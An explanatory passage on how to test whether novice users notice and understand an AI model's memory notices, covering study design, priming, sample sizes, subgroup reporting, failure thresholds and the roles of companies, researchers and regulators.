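Someone who had no part in designing the screen should fill in the table after viewing the screen on both a small phone and a large monitor, since a refusal button that is visible on the monitor may be below the edge of the phone's display. For the last row, the reviewer should ask the assistant the question many times in different words, because its answer will vary. The reviewer also needs to know how the company measures success, because if the product team earns a bonus for every user who has memory on, small changes will probably bring the faulty screen back.

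## Testing whether users were informed

A memory screen can pass every check for deceptive design and still leave a beginner unaware that the assistant saved her diagnosis. Reviewers can't find this problem by reading the screen, because they already know what it means, so someone has to watch beginners use it.

### What click rates leave out

Companies already count how many users tap "Remember" and how many switch memory off. But users who leave memory on may never have seen the switch. *Metrics for Success*, a column on testing privacy choices, points out that a rise in consent after a redesign may mean that the new screen is better or that it tricked more people.

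*Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the cookie choices people made with the ones they preferred. The researchers asked 1,109 Americans to add a product to the basket of an invented online shop, where each person saw one of 12 cookie banners. Of all participants, 86.8% reported making a choice, and 72.7% of those had allowed all cookies, which is about 63% of all participants. When the researchers let participants look at the banner again and asked what they would prefer, only 40.1% wanted to allow all cookies, so at least 23% of participants had allowed more than they wanted.

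Half of those who allowed all cookies said they just wanted to get rid of the banner. Although 74% found it easy to make their preferred choice, only 45.3% of those whose preference was on offer had made it, so asking users whether they were satisfied wouldn't have revealed the problem. Some of the 12 banners were deliberately poor, so the gap may be smaller on a well-designed site.

### What to measure instead

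Habib and Cranor (2022), in *Evaluating the Usability of Privacy Choice Mechanisms*, list seven aspects of a usable privacy choice, including awareness, comprehension and the ability to reverse a decision. For an assistant's memory, five questions cover most of what being informed involves:

- Did the user notice the message?
- Can she say what the assistant saved?
- Can she predict what it would save next?
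- Can she find the entry and delete it?
- Does her account have the setting she says she wants?

The hardest test for users is predicting what the assistant will do. The woman might correctly repeat "you have diabetes" and still not expect the assistant to keep a remark about her sister's divorce.

Users' own ratings of their understanding are a poor substitute for these questions. In the FENCE test, 12 of 15 people rated FENCE's handling of memory as easier to understand than ordinary controls, but this doesn't show whether they understood it correctly. Their behavior with the ordinary controls is more informative. When Xu and colleagues asked them to deal with something they didn't want the assistant to keep, only three found the memory page by themselves, seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget it, and two deleted the conversation. All 15 used AI at least weekly, so novices would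 probably do worse.

Users may also answer correctly by guessing. One cookie design was only a small button in a corner, and nobody used it to make a choice. That group still picked out an average of 2.7 cookie options correctly from a list, compared with 3.5 for the group with the best banner, probably because they remembered other websites. *Bolder is Better* (2021), an experiment with short privacy notices in an app, accounted for guessing by including a group that saw no notice. A test of whether users know what an assistant has saved to memory needs such a group too, because anyone who has just typed "I have diabetes" can guess what the assistant might have saved.

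### Why privacy can't come up first

A participant who has just answered questions about privacy will be looking for it, so she will read the grey notice under the recipes when she would normally skip it. The company will then conclude that the notice works. *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (2020) calls this effect *priming*, in which mentioning a concept makes it come to mind more easily in later questions. Priming can also lead people to give the answer that makes them look good.

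In an experiment reported in *Now that you mention it* (Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues, 2017), people became more cautious about disclosing sensitive information once privacy came up, even when a reassuring introduction described companies' positive attitudes towards it.

Researchers therefore disguise the topic. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) introduced its survey as being about spending money, began with questions about coffee, and avoided the words "tracked" and "privacy". After ten interviews, the interviewers for *Privacy is the Boring Bit* (2018), a study of internet-connected devices, found that their question order was priming people, so they put the most revealing questions last.

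A test of what users notice has to ask about their privacy preferences at the end, because asking earlier can easily give the topic away. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) didn't tell ten computer science students that their study of a chatbot was about privacy. But at least a week before the first session, a survey had asked the students how important it was to protect sensitive information when using chatbots. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) also collected people's privacy preferences before the task, then compared their choices with them.

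### The test, step by step

This test compares the status line "Memory updated" with the itemised notice "Saved for later conversations: you have diabetes. Delete".

1. **Recruit novices and experienced users separately.** Novices have used an assistant a few times at most, and experienced users use one every week. The screening questionnaire should ask about assistants among other apps, such as maps and banking. It can't ask whether people know that assistants remember things, because the question would tell them. Invite everyone to "try an app for planning meals", and look for novices in libraries and evening classes as well as online.

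2. **Assign the notices at random within each group.** Half the novices see the status line and half the itemised notice, and likewise for the experienced users. A smaller number in each group see no notice.

3. **Give them a task that triggers a memory.** Each person gets a new account and a card: "You are cooking for two this week and have just found out that you have diabetes. Ask for three dinners and choose one." The diagnosis is invented, so nobody has to reveal a real one. CDEI's *Active Online Choices* (2021), a report on three British trials with about 2,000 people each, also used an invented person, whose preferences participants had to match in the settings.

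4. **Check that there was something to notice.** *Remembered as Brief* (2026) planted a passing remark in chats about everyday matters such as a dinner menu, then had five models write notes for later use. The notes picked up the subject of the remark in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. So an assistant may sometimes save nothing, and the researcher should check each account and a recording of the screen.

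5. **Question them at once, without the screen.** Start with "Did anything appear besides the recipes?" and go on to "Will the assistant know anything about you next month? What?" Then show them six new remarks, such as "I prefer short answers", and ask which ones the assistant would keep. Run the same remarks through test accounts to find the right answers. Note which question prompted each reply, because wording matters: in the cookie experiment, 66.6% recalled a privacy-related decision, but 86.8% reported one when asked about cookies.

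6. **Ask them to make the assistant forget the diagnosis.** Give no hints. They succeed if the entry is gone, whatever the assistant says in reply. Then describe memory on and memory off in neutral words, ask which they would want for their own chats, and compare the answer with the setting their account had at the end of the dinner task.

7. **Question them again a week later,** with new remarks to predict. Afterwards, explain the real purpose of the study and delete the accounts.

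The delay matters because people forget what they only glanced at. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues gave their students a panel with a button for switching off memory, but at least a week later only two of the ten mentioned switching it off as a way to protect themselves. But novices learn from the first round of questions that the assistant has a memory, so their answers a week later will look better than those of ordinary users. To get an accurate figure, a company should also question a separate group only after the week.

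### How many people to test

Suppose 30% of novices notice the status line, and the company wants to know whether the itemised notice raises this to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. It also wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people who must see each notice is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 162.1

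or 163 after rounding up. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power, and 0.375 is the average of the two shares. Two notices need 326 novices, and testing experienced users separately doubles the total to 652. The people who see no notice come on top.

Some results will be unusable. Habib and colleagues discarded results from 207 of their 1,316 participants (16%), mostly because of a technical fault. At that rate, the company would need to recruit about 775 people to end up with 652, and more if it expects many to miss the second round.

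The smaller the expected improvement, the more people the test needs. To detect a rise from 30% to only 35%, it would need nearly 1,400 people in each group for each notice. Testing whether the new notice helps experienced users more than novices also takes more people, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of two differences. Detecting a 15-point gap between the two improvements takes about twice as many people per notice as the basic test.

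A company that can't afford this can still learn something by testing a message on ten novices. If 30% of all novices would notice the message, there is only a 3% chance that none of the ten would. So if none of them notices it, the company has good reason to change the design.

### How an average can hide a failure among novices

Suppose a company replaces a line of text with a small icon that experienced users recognise from other assistants. It tests both on 1,000 of its users, 900 experienced and 100 new, and asks them whether the assistant saved anything.

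| | Text: users who knew | Icon: users who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced users (900) | 360 (40%) | 540 (60%) |
| Novices (100) | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) |
| All users (1,000) | 390 (39%) | 550 (55%) |

The average rises by 16 points, so the company adopts the icon, even though it informs only a third as many novices as the text did. Recruiting equal numbers of novices and experienced users wouldn't help if the company still looked only at the average, which would be 35% for both designs. The company has to report the two groups separately and judge the design by the novices, who depend most on the notice.

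### What counts as failure and what to change

The company should write down what counts as failure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to call any result a success. No regulator has set limits for failure in tests of an assistant's memory. The limits below are suggestions for novices, and a company could reasonably choose stricter ones for health.

| Measure | Failure | What to change |
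|---|---|---|
| Noticing the message | Fewer than half report it | Move it above the message box, or ask before saving |
| Saying what the assistant saved | Fewer than three quarters of those who noticed can name it | Put the saved fact first, in the largest type |
| Predicting the next save | They do no better than the group without a notice | Add an example of what else the assistant keeps, or save fewer kinds of detail |
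| Finding and deleting the entry | More than one in five fail | Put "Delete" in the notice, and make "forget this" work in the chat |
| Having the setting they want | More than one in ten have memory on and don't want it | Start with memory off, or make users choose |

To find the cause of a failure, the company can show the same notice to new people and ask them to read it carefully before answering. *Metrics for Success* calls this a test of *focused attention*, while someone busy with a task gives the notice *unfocused attention*. If careful readers understand the notice, its wording is fine and the company should change its position or timing. If they don't, making the notice more prominent would only confuse more people. The labels in the cookie experiment had this kind of problem. Only 16% of people picked the right meaning of "functional cookies", and the most common answer was that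 the site couldn't work without them.

After a change, the company should repeat the test on people who haven't taken part before. If two or three redesigns still leave most novices unaware that the assistant saved a diagnosis, the company should stop relying on a notice and ask users before the assistant saves one.

### Who should run the tests

European and British regulators recommend user testing but don't require it. According to IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, the Article 29 Working Party's draft EU guidelines told companies to check regularly whether their information still suited its actual audience. In the final version, the Working Party says only that companies "can test" the information if they are uncertain. It adds that they may wish to try out different formats on users before launch, and that documenting this would help them show they chose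 a suitable one.

In the UK, the ICO's *Should we test, review and update our privacy information?* advises companies to ask a sample of customers to read a draft and comment on it. Because these customers are asked to read the draft, a notice that nobody sees in practice could pass the test. The ICO's audit guidance also lists user testing, but under "options to consider" rather than as a way to meet its expectations.

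The company is in the best position to run the full test. It can show different notices to real users at random, confirm what the assistant saved and check whether a deletion worked. But it gains when users leave memory on, and it can choose an easy measure or publish only the flattering results. *Metrics for Success* argues that regulators should require rigorous testing whenever they demand improvements to a privacy choice. For an assistant's memory, the company could sensibly supply the accounts and records while an independent group recruits the participants, sets the limits in advance and publishes everything.

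Outside researchers can do much of this testing without the company's help. They can give participants new accounts on the real product, record their screens and ask all five questions. Habib and colleagues paid $5 per person for about 16 minutes. At that rate, 775 people would cost roughly $3,900, though novices are harder to find and the second round costs extra. Researchers can also compare notices that the company doesn't offer by altering the page with a browser plugin, as Nouwens and colleagues did with cookie banners.

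Researchers can also build a copy of an assistant. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) made an imitation of ChatGPT that sent messages to an OpenAI model and could show a privacy panel before sending them. Without the panel, students mostly concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. A copy like this is good for testing whether people notice a message, but its "memory" was only the last seven messages, so it couldn't be used to test whether people can predict what the real ChatGPT saves.

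Outsiders can't search a company's database to confirm a deletion or draw a random sample of its users to find out how many have a setting they don't want. A regulator can ask for that evidence, because the GDPR already requires companies to be able to show that they are transparent.
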